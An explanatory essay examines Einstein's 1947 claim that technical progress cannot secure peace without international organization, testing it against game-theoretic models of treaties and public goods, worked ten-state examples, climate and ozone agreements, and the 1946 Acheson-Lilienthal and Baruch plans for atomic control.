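# Can technology solve global problems before nations learn to cooperate? Einstein's claim and the evidence

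## What Einstein wrote and what the claim could mean

In the autumn of 1947 Albert Einstein published an open letter urging the United Nations General Assembly to begin building a world government. American atomic bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki two years earlier. The United States and the Soviet Union were settling into hostile blocs, and governments had failed to agree on international control of atomic energy. The letter included a claim that people still repeat, usually in a looser form: technical progress cannot solve the world's problems while relations between states remain unsettled. The claim also bears on vaccines, the ozone layer, the climate and artificial intelligence, where it matters how much a technology can do in a world of separate governments and how much has to wait until those governments agree.

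In the key passage, which Green (2003) reprints in *Albert Einstein*, a selection of the political writings, Einstein wrote that technological development "has not increased the stability and the welfare of humanity". He thought that because nations had failed to organize relations among themselves, technology had instead added to the dangers facing "peace and the very existence of mankind". A second reprint, The Mahurangi Magazine's *To the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1947), has the same words. The two texts differ only in small ways. The magazine prints an extra opening sentence about a "vicious circle", has "impact" where the sense requires Green's "impasse", and takes its closing sentence from *Einstein on Peace*, the collection edited by Otto Nathan and Heinz Norden.

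The popular version, "technology cannot solve global problems until international relations are resolved", is a paraphrase, and it is stronger than what Einstein wrote. He was describing what had happened up to 1947, and his subject was war and the bomb, with a passing mention of economic reconstruction. He did not write that technology is unable to solve global problems. He did use "until" in the letter, but for a narrower claim, that there could "never be complete agreement" on atomic control or general disarmament until states modified "the traditional concept of national sovereignty". The paraphrase extends that condition from weapons to global problems in general.

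Even in the original, the word "welfare" goes too far, and Einstein partly conceded this the following summer. In a draft message to a congress of intellectuals, held at Vassar College in a copy dated July 1948, he wrote that inventions had "largely liberated humans from hard physical labor" but had also become means of enslavement and mass killing. In 1947 he had argued at length for the part of the sentence about stability, not the part about welfare.

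### How the argument runs

Sovereignty, which Einstein wanted states to modify, is the principle that a state holds final authority within its own territory and answers to no higher power. A sovereign government that signs a treaty can later leave it or quietly break it, and the other signatories have no police force to make it comply.

Einstein considered what a responsible government would do in such a world. With no reliable authority to keep the peace, its leaders "are obliged to act on the assumption of eventual war". They station troops in strategic places, stockpile uranium, train conscripts and guard secrets. Each step increases general fear and distrust, so the rival government does the same, and both move closer to the war they were preparing to survive. National armaments, however strong, therefore give no nation military security.

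Einstein wrote that as long as governments regard atomic energy and armaments as vital to their security, "no nation will give more than lip service to international treaties". In his view, a disarmament treaty therefore has to wait until law is guaranteed and enforced everywhere, so that no single state carries the burden of its own military safety. This is the role of what he called a supranational authority, a body above states that can make rules and enforce them on its members.

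He returned to the mechanism in a talk dated 10 June 1948, the typescript of which is in Vassar College's collection. He said the United States and the Soviet Union were each gathering dependent allies and military bases in case of war. Each move threatened the other side and set off an almost automatic reaction, which the first government then took as proof that its rival meant to rule the world. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke the same steps from them. Einstein concluded that "no peace is possible without a supranational solution to the security problem". Einstein's *Arms Can Bring No Security* (March 1950) makes the same point, describing an arms race in which every step looks like the unavoidable consequence of the one before.

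Einstein's argument is more general than its date suggests, for two reasons. First, he attributed the strains between the United States and Russia to their position as strong states with no authority above them, rather than to ideology. He thought the strains would have been much the same if both countries had been capitalist, or communist, or monarchies. The argument should therefore hold for any pair of strong states and any weapon they both think they need. Second, he thought the problem existed before the bomb. In a 1945 interview, which Green reprints as *Atomic War or Peace*, he said that atomic energy had merely made the problem more urgent, and that the change was quantitative, not qualitative. In his view, war between great sovereign powers had already been certain, and the bomb meant that it would kill more people.

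He later shifted on this second point. By July 1948 he was writing of an "entirely new" military situation, because no protection existed against the new weapons and a state could no longer defend its own territory and citizens. The 1945 view implies that technology only makes an old failure more dangerous, while the 1948 view implies that it gives states a new reason to want a world organization, because they can no longer protect themselves.

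The July 1948 draft also shows why Einstein was confident that an authority would work. He observed that selfish impulses outweigh generous ones in a city, yet the police keep direct violence rare and people live together tolerably. He saw the same pattern inside most states, but almost total anarchy between them. He reasoned that a world government could control conflict between states as police and courts control it within them. This analogy is important to his thinking, but it has an obvious gap, because no city resident has a weapon comparable to the atomic arsenal a state could hold before a world government was formed.

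Einstein proposed that the United Nations General Assembly stand above the Security Council, where the great powers hold vetoes, that voters elect its delegates directly, and that it stay in permanent session. If the Soviet Union refused to join after sincere efforts to win it over, he thought the other countries should form a partial world government that covered at least two-thirds of the world's major industrial and economic areas and stayed open to new members. Four Soviet scientists replied within the year, in an essay reprinted in *Doctor Einstein Mistaken Notions and A Reply to the Soviet Scientists* (Vavilov, Frumkin and colleagues, 1948).

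In the 1945 interview, Einstein said that he feared the tyranny of a world government, but that he feared another war more. He also expected a world government to come in any case, either by agreement among states or by one power dominating the rest by force after a war or a series of wars.

Einstein's plan is circular, as he came close to admitting. It requires governments that do not trust each other enough to give up a weapon to trust each other enough to give up their armies. In the 1947 letter he dismissed the problem, writing that "the only real step toward world government is world government itself". In June 1948 he wrote that before anyone could seek a solution, the great powers "must work toward regaining the mutual trust lost", through patient negotiation that respected the vital needs of other nations. But he had just explained that arming destroys trust and that only a supranational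 authority can stop the arming. If some trust can grow without that authority, the authority is not strictly a precondition; if none can, the plan cannot begin.

Suppose two rival states each rank four outcomes from best to worst: being armed while the other is not, mutual disarmament, an arms race, and being unarmed while the other is armed. Each state does better by arming, whatever its rival does, so both arm and get their third choice when they could have had their second. This is a coordination failure, an outcome worse for all parties than one they could reach by acting together. Promises do not help because each side gains by breaking them, so an enforcer looks like the natural solution.

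If only one preference changes, so that each state prefers mutual disarmament to holding the advantage, arming is still the safe reply to an armed rival, but a state that is confident its rival has disarmed will disarm too. The two can still fail to coordinate and end up in an arms race. This failure is easier to fix, though, because good evidence about what the other side is doing might be enough.

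Einstein's prescription was for the first case, though his description often fits the second. In June 1948 he said that "all nations are thirsting for peace" and that everyone knew war now meant destruction on an unprecedented scale. If he was right, his own premises allow for agreements that work without a world government, and the claim that treaties on vital weapons can only ever receive lip service has to be checked against the record.

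### Organization lagging behind invention

Einstein had expressed the thought behind the 1947 sentence more than a quarter of a century earlier. In March 1921, in his letter *To Emmanuel Carvallo* (1921), he asked his French colleague when Europe would see that it was doomed if its political organization lagged behind what technology had made possible. Two years later, in *Comments upon the Present Situation in Europe*, he wrote that political development had also failed to keep pace with economic needs, which had changed in a short time, and that the interests of single states would have to give way to those of a larger community.

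*The 1932 Disarmament Conference*, an article in The Nation about the coming conference in Geneva, is the fullest early version of the claim. Einstein dated it from Berlin on 4 September 1931. He wrote that a hundred years of invention could have made human life carefree and happy if "the organizing power of man" had grown as fast as his inventions. Instead, he thought the achievements of the machine age were as dangerous as a razor in the hands of a small child. Wonderful means of production had brought "only care and hunger", and he considered the inventions for destroying life the worst of all.

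The article makes a broader complaint than the 1947 letter and proposes a milder remedy. It covers hunger as well as war, since people could produce enough but had failed to organize the benefits, and it doesn't call for a world government. Einstein thought that most leaders honestly wished to abolish war but that inherited national traditions stood in the way. He blamed military training for keeping those traditions alive and, in the fuller of The Nation's two online versions, also a press dependent on the military and the larger industries. He put his hope in public opinion, mutual confidence, and careful preparation through private talks between pairs of governments. "You cannot substitute intellect for moral conduct in this matter", he wrote. By the time of the letter, sixteen years later, he had largely stopped relying on moral conduct and wanted an institution that would work without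 it.

A better-known remark makes the same point. At a conference in Princeton in January 1946, someone asked Einstein why people who could discover the structure of the atom had been unable to devise the political means to keep it from destroying them. He is supposed to have answered that it was simple, because "politics is more difficult than physics". The evidence for this is thin. Today in Science History's *Politics is more difficult than physics* traces the remark to a letter by Grenville Clark, a lawyer and leading advocate of world government, which the *New York Times* printed on 22 April 1955, four days after Einstein's death. Rauner Library's *World Peace Through World Law* (2015), a post by a Dartmouth College library that holds letters between the two men, reports that Clark overheard the exchange himself. But in Clark's letter, as Today in Science History quotes it, another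 participant came up to him after a session and repeated what Einstein had just said. By that account, the remark was passed on by two people and printed nine years later. Einstein may well have said something like it, since it agrees with his other writing on the subject, but the exact wording is too poorly sourced to support much of an argument. The remark also claims only that politics is harder than physics, not that physics is useless without it.

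Other sayings have no source at all. The most popular is "I fear the day that technology will surpass our human interaction", which goes on to predict a generation of idiots and usually accompanies photographs of young people looking at their phones. Snopes, the fact-checking site, found no published instance from before 2012. A shorter line, "our technology has surpassed our humanity", sounds much closer to the 1931 article, but Snopes traced it back only as far as the 1995 American film *Powder*. Einstein did write something similar in a telegram to prominent Americans in May 1946, where he said that the power of the atom had "changed everything save our modes of thinking". Today in Science History's *Albert Einstein Quotes* lists this sentence with its source.

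### Where Einstein expected technology to help

In November 1924, however, Einstein wrote on an album page in Berlin that technology works "für internationale Verständigung" (for international understanding) by creating weapons so dreadful that they deter war and economic dependencies between states that are hard to break. His editors later printed this single sentence as *Statement on Technology* (1924).

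The published English translation of the 1924 statement leaves out half of this. In it, technology merely "operates in international relations" by the same two routes, without any indication of whether it helps states agree. The German is plainly a claim that technology brings states closer to agreement, since it has *für* ("for") before *Verständigung*, which means coming to an understanding.

One sentence in an album is weak evidence of a settled view, but Einstein expressed similar ideas elsewhere. In October 1914, two months into the First World War, he signed a manifesto to Europeans, written with the physician Georg Friedrich Nicolai, which stated that technology and transport were pushing humanity towards a common world culture even as the war was breaking down cooperation. In June 1922 he told a meeting of German and French pacifists in the Reichstag that technology had shrunk the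 distances between peoples and spread production across the world. According to Princeton University Press' *Introduction to Volume 13* of his collected papers, he concluded that peoples therefore needed to work together in a "larger political organization". In August 1930, opening a radio exhibition in Berlin, he predicted that broadcasting would help to reconcile nations by giving them a lively and mostly likeable picture of one another.

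Siegfried Grundmann, who has written at length on Einstein's Berlin years, defends the manifesto as a sober analysis but calls the radio speech naive. He notes that Joseph Goebbels, who opened the same exhibition three years later, understood far better than Einstein how radio could be used to manipulate the masses. The example is a fair warning about arguments of this kind, because knowing that a technology can carry friendly contact across a border tells us little about what the government controlling it will send.

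Einstein's *Impact of Science on the Development of Pacifism* (1922) comes closest to connecting his hopeful statements with his gloomy ones. He observed that natural scientists lean towards international understanding because their subject is universal and they need partners abroad for their work. But he thought the deeper effect of science was material, because inventions had tied national economies together and military technology had helped make every war internationally significant. In the last lines of *Science and Pacifism*, he wrote that once people had grasped this, "after sufficient calamitous experiences", they would find the will to create organizations with the power to prevent wars.

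On this account, technology makes a larger political order necessary, and then painful experience makes people willing to build it. The danger comes in the interval between the two. The 1947 letter is consistent with this, but its tone is very different, because by then another calamity threatened to leave too few people to learn from it. Einstein had also given up on one of the two mechanisms of 1924, the idea that national armaments would guarantee peace if they were dreadful enough.

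### Four claims

Between 1914 and 1950, Einstein made several distinct claims about technology and politics, and people who quote him tend to treat them as one. Four are worth separating because different evidence bears on each. Two more terms help in stating them. A global public good, such as a stable climate, benefits every country whether or not that country helped pay for it. Free-riding means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it. Governments are tempted to free-ride whenever a public good is expensive, because a government that expects others to pay can save its money. If enough governments reason this way, nobody provides the good. Free-riding is therefore a common cause of coordination failure, even among countries that are not hostile to each other.

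The most sweeping interpretation is the priority claim, that no global problem can be solved before states reach a political settlement. This is the popular paraphrase taken literally. Einstein asserted it only for atomic control and general disarmament. Because the claim is universal, it fails if people have clearly solved even one serious worldwide problem while the great powers were still rivals. Its defenders could answer that such a success needed some agreement between governments, if only on that one problem. But then "settlement" means an ordinary treaty or joint programme rather than a new world order, and the claim amounts to little more than that cooperation is sometimes useful.

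The ceiling claim, which is the one in the 1931 article, is that coordination failures limit how much people benefit from technology. If it is right, technology can still do a great deal without agreement, but less than it could with it. Testing the claim requires comparing what a technology achieved with what it could have achieved, then showing that the gap arose because governments failed to act together, and not because of cost, bad design or poverty within countries. The second step is hard because nobody can observe what would have happened if the governments had cooperated.

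In the key sentence of 1947, Einstein made the danger claim, that technology adds danger when nations don't coordinate. The claim is conditional because he blamed the bomb's effect on the failure of international organization, which implies that the same physics under a working authority would have been safe or even useful. The relevant evidence is whether risk rises as a technology spreads among unregulated rivals, and whether it falls when they reach an agreement, including one far short of world government. A person can consistently accept the danger claim and reject the priority claim, since some technologies may solve global problems in a divided world while others make it more dangerous.

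The last claim, the repair claim of 1924, is that technology can itself improve relations between states. Einstein named deterrence and economic dependence as the means and later added broadcasting. Another possible means is instruments that let one state see what another is doing, which would be important if mistrust rather than greed drives arms races. The repair claim conflicts with the priority claim, because if technology can help to produce a political settlement, the settlement does not always have to come first. It is easier to reconcile with the danger claim, because the same invention can both improve relations and create danger. Einstein credited terrible weapons with deterring war in 1924, but in 1947 he said that stockpiling them was hastening "the final catastrophe".

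## When a problem needs many states and when one is enough

How much a technology can achieve without a political settlement depends largely on how many governments have to act. If one country can deal with a problem alone and finds it worth the money, the priority claim is false for that problem. If every country has to act, or refrain from something, an invention may change little until they agree. The economist Scott Barrett organizes *Why Cooperate?* around these differences, with separate chapters on single best efforts, weakest links, aggregate efforts and mutual restraint. Another chapter covers common standards, such as units of time, where states mostly want to do whatever the others do and have little reason to cheat.

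### Four types of problem

A single best effort is a problem that one capable country or group can solve for everyone. The usual example is an asteroid on course for Earth. A state able to deflect it would gain far more than the mission cost, even if nobody else paid, and everyone else would be saved too. *Why Cooperate?* (Anomaly, 2009), a review of Barrett's book of the same title, adds the example of satellite navigation, which one country can build for its own use and people everywhere can then use. Technology can solve problems like these almost entirely without an agreement between countries.

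One country can be enough only if it is capable of solving the problem and has a strong enough reason to pay. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett explains that if the country that gains most from a project gains more than the whole project costs, it will probably go ahead, as the United States did with polio vaccines. If the project costs more than any one country gains but less than all of them gain together, they have to pool their money, as European states did when they founded the physics laboratory CERN by treaty in 1953. Rich countries' research can also do a great deal of unintended good abroad. One estimate that Barrett cites put the resulting boost to developing countries' output at about $22 billion in a single year, almost half of what they received in official aid. But tropical diseases fared badly because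 the countries with the laboratories didn't have those diseases. In 2000, only a tenth of global research money went to the nine-tenths of the disease burden that falls on the world's poorest people. Anomaly adds that even when one country has enough reason to act, its leaders would still prefer another capable country to pay.

In a weakest-link problem, the country that does the least determines the result for everyone. A disease isn't eradicated while it persists in any country, so even an excellent vaccine needs a working campaign wherever infection survives. Drug resistance is similar, since careless prescribing in one country can breed resistant bacteria that travellers carry to all the others. Without cooperation, a rich country can use a vaccine to protect its own people but not to end the disease.

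The agreement may still be fairly easy to reach. Once every other country has eliminated a disease, the last one may gain enough from eliminating it and ending vaccination to do so without further persuasion. In that case, governments need only be confident that the others will eliminate it too. If the last country would still prefer not to, they also need enforcement. If it is willing but too poor, richer countries can pay, although each has a reason to let the others do so.

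Protecting the ozone layer and the climate are aggregate efforts, which means that success depends on the sum of what all countries do. Monaco's emissions hardly matter, so not every country has to take part, but most of the large emitters do. A country acting alone will usually cut some pollution, because the first cuts cost almost nothing. It stops when the next cut would cost more than the country itself gains, long before the cost exceeds the gain to the whole world. Its efforts may also push polluting industries abroad, which economists call leakage. Barrett (2009), in *The Coming Global Climate–Technology Revolution*, rejected the popular comparison between tackling climate change and the Apollo programme or the Manhattan Project, because one government could finish those projects, whereas clean technologies have to spread through markets all over the world. Deliberately cooling the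 planet would instead be a single best effort, though it would have its own problems.

Mutual restraint means that every capable country refrains from something, such as using or testing nuclear weapons. Refraining costs no money, so countries have no expense to divide, but each may be tempted to act while the others refrain. Technology helps least with this kind of problem, because invention created the temptation. It can help indirectly, through instruments that show whether other countries are refraining.

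This type also assumes that everyone would be better off if all held back, and people may dispute that. Barrett counted bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods. Anomaly objected that many people have no informed opinion on either, that further innovation might remove the dangers, and that Barrett relied on a moral view of what is good for the public. The objection matters for any new technology whose benefits are still uncertain, because governments that disagree about whether restraint is desirable have more than a coordination problem.

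One invention can also pose several types of problem. The research group AI Impacts (2016) applied Barrett's scheme to very powerful AI. It classed the technical work of making such a system safe as a single best effort, because one group's solution could serve everybody. It classed keeping governments from seizing the benefits for themselves as mutual restraint.

### Ten states and a clean power plant

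Cheaper technology may not help an aggregate effort. In an example constructed here to illustrate this, ten identical states can each build one clean power plant. Each plant gives every state a benefit of 0.2, and the state that builds it pays the whole cost, which is initially 1.1.

Each plant costs the state that builds it 1.1 and gives each of the ten states 0.2. Building therefore leaves a state 0.9 worse off whatever the others do, so no state builds and none gains anything. If all ten built, each would receive 10 × 0.2 = 2.0 and pay 1.1, for a net gain of 0.9.

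Now suppose that some of the states sign a treaty and its members do whatever is best for them as a group. If six members build, each receives 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 and pays 1.1, a gain of 0.1. Five members would each receive only 1.0 for the same 1.1, so a treaty of five would build nothing. No member would therefore leave a treaty of six, because the other five would stop building and it would lose its gain of 0.1. A treaty of seven would not last, because each member would gain 1.4 − 1.1 = 0.3, but one that left would gain 1.2 from the other six plants and pay nothing. With six members gaining 0.1 each and four outsiders gaining 1.2 each, the total net benefit is 0.6 + 4.8 = 5.4.

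Then engineers halve the cost of a plant to 0.55. Three members are now enough to make building worthwhile, since each receives 0.6 and gains 0.05, while two would lose 0.15 each. A fourth member would gain 0.25 by staying and 0.6 by leaving, so it leaves, and the stable treaty shrinks to three members. These three gain 0.15 in total and the seven outsiders gain 0.6 each. The states build half as many plants as before, and their combined gain falls to 0.15 + 4.2 = 4.35.

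If building costs each state 0.15 and brings that state a benefit of 0.2, all ten build without a treaty, and each gains a net 1.85.

| Cost of a plant | States that build | Total net benefit | Total if all ten built |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.90 | 10, by treaty | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.50 | 8, by treaty | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 1.10 | 6, by treaty | 5.40 | 9.00 |
| 0.55 | 3, by treaty | 4.35 | 14.50 |
| 0.30 | 2, by treaty | 3.40 | 17.00 |
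| 0.15 | 10, without a treaty | 18.50 | 18.50 |

Cheaper technology replaces agreement only once a state's own cost falls below its own benefit, which is 0.2 here. Above that threshold, a fall in cost can do harm, because a treaty that needs fewer members to be worthwhile lets more states leave the work to others. A fall in cost from 1.9 to 1.1 still raises the total, as does any fall too small to change the number of members. But over most of the range, the gap between what the states achieve and what they could keeps widening as the technology improves, which illustrates the ceiling claim.

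### Why treaties stay small in theory

*On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) surveys models in which states choose both how much to emit and how much to invest in clean energy. Even before they discuss treaties, they invest too little. When one country builds windmills and burns less fuel, the damage from one more tonne of emissions falls slightly for everybody, and other countries respond by burning a little more. The country foresees this and builds fewer windmills. Its windmills are in effect a global public good, even if nobody abroad uses their electricity or copies their design. Governments also react to one another year after year, which worsens the underinvestment because a country that neglects clean energy can expect others to make up some of the shortfall.

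The prospect of negotiations can reduce investment further. A country that already has plenty of clean energy can cut its emissions cheaply, so the others press it to accept a larger share of the cuts. Governments expect this and invest less until the bargaining is over. Harstad shows that a series of short agreements can therefore leave every country worse off than no agreement. As evidence, he cites a 2008 *New York Times* report in which leaders seeking concessions complained that countries such as Denmark had a built-in advantage because they already relied more on renewable energy. His remedy is longer agreements with tighter limits. The effect also complicates any plan to develop the technology first and negotiate afterwards, since governments that expect to negotiate later have a reason to develop less now.

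The best-known result in this literature is that, in the standard model, no treaty with more than three members is stable. The model assumes that each country chooses how deeply to cut, each further cut costs more than the last, and every unit cut benefits all countries equally. Members take one another's benefits into account, so a larger treaty makes deeper cuts. In suitable units, each member of a treaty with *m* members gains (*m* − 1)²/2, while a country that leaves gains (*m* − 1)(*m* − 2) from the cuts the others still make. With three members both figures are 2, so nobody gains by leaving. With four, staying is worth 4.5 and leaving is worth 6. The limit of three holds whatever the cuts cost and however large the benefit, because both cancel out of the comparison.

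The ten-state treaty can keep six members because its plants are all-or-nothing, so if one member leaves, the others stop building altogether. In the standard model, the remaining members only make slightly smaller cuts, so a country loses much less by leaving.

Real treaties have many more than three members. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, 37 countries accepted binding limits on their greenhouse gas emissions, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 includes nearly every country. One explanation is that large treaties require little of their members. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a climate treaty has to attract members, keep them compliant and require substantial cuts, and that it is easy to design one that does only one or two of these. He noted that the United Nations' framework convention on climate change had almost universal membership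 and perfect compliance, but did not require its parties to reduce their emissions.

Modest treaties can still be worth having. In Harstad's version, if members weigh others' gains at only a fraction *w* of their own, the largest stable treaty has 1 + 2/*w* members, or 5 when *w* is one half and 21 when it is one tenth. The formulas also imply that each of the 21 cuts as much as each of the three in the ambitious treaty, because the larger membership makes up for the lower ambition. Lowering ambition therefore helps until no important countries are left to recruit.

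Treaties of 5, 8, 13 or 20 members can also be stable in the same model if governments foresee that their own departure would lead others to leave. The figure of three therefore depends on particular equations and a particular sequence of moves. The more general difficulty is that the more a treaty achieves, the more a country can gain by staying outside it.

### Treaties about technology

Treaties that limit emissions attract few committed members, so Barrett (2006), in *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies*, asked whether states would do better to agree on technology instead. According to the summary by Hoel and de Zeeuw (2009), in *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?*, he found that such treaties generally do no better, except for technologies with increasing returns, which become more attractive to each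 country as more of the others adopt them.

Suppose that a plant still costs 1.1 for any of the ten states that builds alone, but that the cost falls by 0.12 for every other state that builds. When nine others are building, the tenth plant costs only 0.02. A state that stayed out would save 0.02 and lose 0.2, so no state stays out. The treaty only has to get eight states to commit. The last two then join out of self-interest, and after that none of the ten has a reason to withdraw.

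Barrett describes a real case, oil tankers, in his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods. Tankers used to fill their empty oil tanks with seawater for the return voyage and then flush the oily water into the sea. From the 1920s governments negotiated over how much oil a ship could release and where, but they could not monitor or enforce the limits. In the 1970s they adopted a convention that required separate tanks for the seawater instead. An inspector can easily see whether a ship has these, and ports can turn away ships that don't. As more ports did so, the new design became more valuable to shipowners, who built more ships that way, which made it easier for other ports to follow. By November 2003 the convention had 127 parties with almost 97 percent of the world's tonnage. Governments still had to agree on the requirement, but it became easier to keep as more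 of them adopted it.

However, Narita and Wagner show in *Expectation-Driven Climate Treaties with Breakthrough Technologies* that increasing returns also make each country less certain about what the others will adopt, which makes it harder to coordinate on the good outcome. In the altered ten-state example, building no plants is as stable as building ten, because a state that built first and found no followers would lose 0.9. Many clean technologies may not have strong enough increasing returns in any case.

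Hoel and de Zeeuw accepted most of Barrett's analysis but disputed his pessimism about other technologies. Barrett had assumed that a breakthrough needs a certain amount of research and then costs a fixed sum to adopt. Hoel and de Zeeuw assumed that further research makes adoption cheaper, and they had countries decide on membership before paying for the research rather than afterwards. Enough research could then lower the cost of adoption to what a single country gains from adopting, and every country would adopt without a treaty.

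In the ten-state example (without the increasing returns), this means lowering the cost of a plant to 0.2. Each state would then gain 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8, so the ten could split a research bill of up to 18. No state would cut its share, because the research would then fall short and nobody would build. Hoel and de Zeeuw's general condition is that the bill must not exceed *N*(*N* − 1) times one country's benefit from one adoption, where *N* is the number of countries.

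A treaty can improve on this even split. In some cases its members gain by paying for extra research, even though outsiders get the results for free. In others they do less research and adopt the technology as a large group, while outsiders keep the old one. Such a treaty can have many members, because if one left, the rest would return to the even split, which is worth less to the country that left. If research costs too much for the even split to work, Barrett's result applies again, and the only stable treaty is one that barely pays for itself.

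The reply shows that the stage at which countries cooperate matters, but the arrangement it relies on is fragile. Spending nothing is also stable, because a country that expects others to contribute nothing would waste its own contribution. The model also leaves out uncertainty about whether the research will succeed, which in practice could let a government quietly underpay and blame a disappointing result on the science. Still, research has a practical advantage over emission cuts, because countries can fund it jointly for a limited time without policing one another's economies for decades. Barrett had himself proposed joint funding of basic research, along with common technology standards, in *Towards a Better Climate Treaty*, mainly because such a scheme would not require enforcement.

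### Punishment without a world government

The discussion so far has assumed that states choose only once. They then face what game theorists call a prisoners' dilemma, like the two rivals who both arm although both would be better off disarmed. Barrett (1999) calls the absence of a central authority "fatal to the collective good" when the players meet only once. But governments deal with one another year after year and can respond to what the others did before.

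Suppose the ten states decide every year whether to run their plants, at a cost of 1.1 a year each, and all of them will stop for good if any one stops. A state that keeps running its plant gains 0.9 every year. A state that stops gains 1.8 from the other nine plants for one year and nothing afterwards. A state therefore does better to keep running its plant if it values a gain next year at least half as much as the same gain now. Harstad finds the same threshold of one half in his model. Such a treaty is a self-enforcing agreement, which each member prefers to keep although no higher authority compels it. In principle, it answers Einstein's argument that nations will never give more than lip service to treaties on matters they consider vital.

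Cheaper technology also looks better in this setting. If running a plant costs 0.55 a year, a state need only value next year's gain at about a fifth of this year's to have reason to stay in. In the one-time treaty, the lower cost did harm because a state could leave and count on the others to continue. It can't do that when the others respond to any departure by stopping too.

Monitoring is just as important. If states have only an even chance of noticing that one of them has stopped cooperating, the weight they must put on next year's gain rises from one half to two thirds. If they notice a quarter of the time, it rises to four fifths. Harstad concludes that better monitoring allows deeper cuts. Clean energy also helps, because a country with plenty of it gains less by breaking a limit on emissions. The best self-enforcing treaty may therefore require more investment in clean energy than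 would otherwise make sense. Technology can make agreement easier in these ways, in line with the repair claim, although investment in oil drilling has the opposite effect.

All this depends on whether a government believes the threat. Once one state had stopped, the other nine would still gain 9 × 0.2 − 1.1 = 0.7 a year each by continuing, so they would have good reason to break their promise to stop. A treaty that takes effect only if all ten sign has the same weakness, because nine would want to go ahead without the tenth. In his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett explains that a punishment must be severe enough to deter and also credible, meaning that the countries imposing it do better than they would by not imposing it. Two countries that share a polluted lake can often meet both conditions. This is harder with many countries, since withholding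 a global public good from one means withholding it from all. When the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, other countries carried it out anyway.

Trade restrictions are a better weapon because a country can impose them on one partner at a time. Barrett gives the example of the tariffs that the United States imposed on imported steel in 2002. The World Trade Organization ruled against them, and the European Union prepared tariffs of its own on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that both parties hoped to win in the next presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start in December 2003, so the European Union never had to impose them, and nobody used force against the United States.

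Trade measures do not always work as well. Members of the Atlantic tuna convention agreed to limit their catches, but healthier stocks gave outsiders more reason to fish. Members imposed trade restrictions on some countries that ignored the limits, so the threat was credible. But it was not severe, because the convention had only about 35 parties and restricted countries could still sell to a large market elsewhere. The ozone treaty's trade measures were more effective, partly because so many countries joined.

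These models mostly leave out politics within countries. Harstad treats each government as a single decision-maker acting for its voters and leaves elections and lobbying to other work. Most of the analysis also assumes that all countries are alike, but differences between them can help or hurt. A very large country may gain enough to act alone, and rich countries can pay poor ones to take part, but a treaty that suits one country may cost another too much. There is also little evidence to test the theory against, since Harstad counts only two global climate agreements, Kyoto and Paris.

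The most serious omission for Einstein's subject is military power. States in these models care only about their own gains, but a government that fears a rival also cares about the rival's gains and may refuse a bargain that would make both richer. The punishments also work only if a cheated country survives to respond, and a state that gave up its atomic bombs while its rival secretly kept some could not count on surviving.

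## The atomic bomb: international control fails and deterrence takes its place

When Einstein wrote his letter, governments had already tried something close to the remedy he wanted. In December 1945 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to create a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The following year the American government, which had the world's only atomic bombs, offered to hand the technology to an international authority with power over all states. This attempt at mutual restraint had failed by the end of 1946.

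### An authority to own the uranium

Five consultants to the State Department drew up the plan in about seven weeks. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, supplied the central idea. The other three were company executives. The group set out the plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). Most people call it *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state whose committee supervised the work.

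The consultants began with the difficulty of detecting violations. Reactors that burn uranium also make plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. If every country ran its own mines and reactors and promised to use them peacefully, inspectors would have to work out what each operator intended. The consultants thought no inspectorate could do this, so they proposed that only an international Atomic Development Authority be allowed to mine uranium or run a dangerous plant. Anyone else who did so would be breaking the rules, whatever their stated purpose.

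The Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium and run the mines, refineries and stockpiles. It would take over the reactors that made plutonium and the plants that separated uranium, including the American ones at Hanford and Oak Ridge. It would also research atomic explosives, so that no government could find a new route to the bomb before the Authority knew of it.

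Countries and companies could still do safer work under licence, such as running small research reactors and, after some years, power stations. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, which the consultants believed nobody could readily use in a bomb. They were wrong, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which draws lessons from the episode for governing other dangerous technologies.

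The consultants expected little formal inspection except of raw materials. The Authority's geologists would have the right to enter any region, and its engineers would learn what was happening in licensed plants while helping to run them. The consultants thought nobody could keep a weapons programme secret, because it would need so many large operations between the mine and the bomb.

The scheme also provided for its own failure. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one state seized those on its territory, the others would be warned and would still have plants on theirs. The scheme therefore relied, in the last resort, on other states' ability to arm themselves.

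The Authority would take control in stages, beginning with raw materials and ending with explosives, and the United States would release its secrets in the same order. Acheson's committee estimated that the earliest disclosures might shorten a well-equipped rival's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. Neither the committee nor the consultants set a date for the United States to stop making bombs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured American readers that their country would still have the advantage in atomic weapons if the plan broke down during the transition.

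### Baruch's penalties and Gromyko's ban

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal. Baruch kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private industry. His main addition, in the speech of 14 June known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), was punishment for any state that held or used a bomb, held or separated material for one, seized the Authority's property, obstructed its work or ran a dangerous project without a licence. He left the penalties for governments to decide but insisted that they be swift and certain. Under his plan, no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. He thought a state might produce a bomb within twelve months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate.

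The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place.

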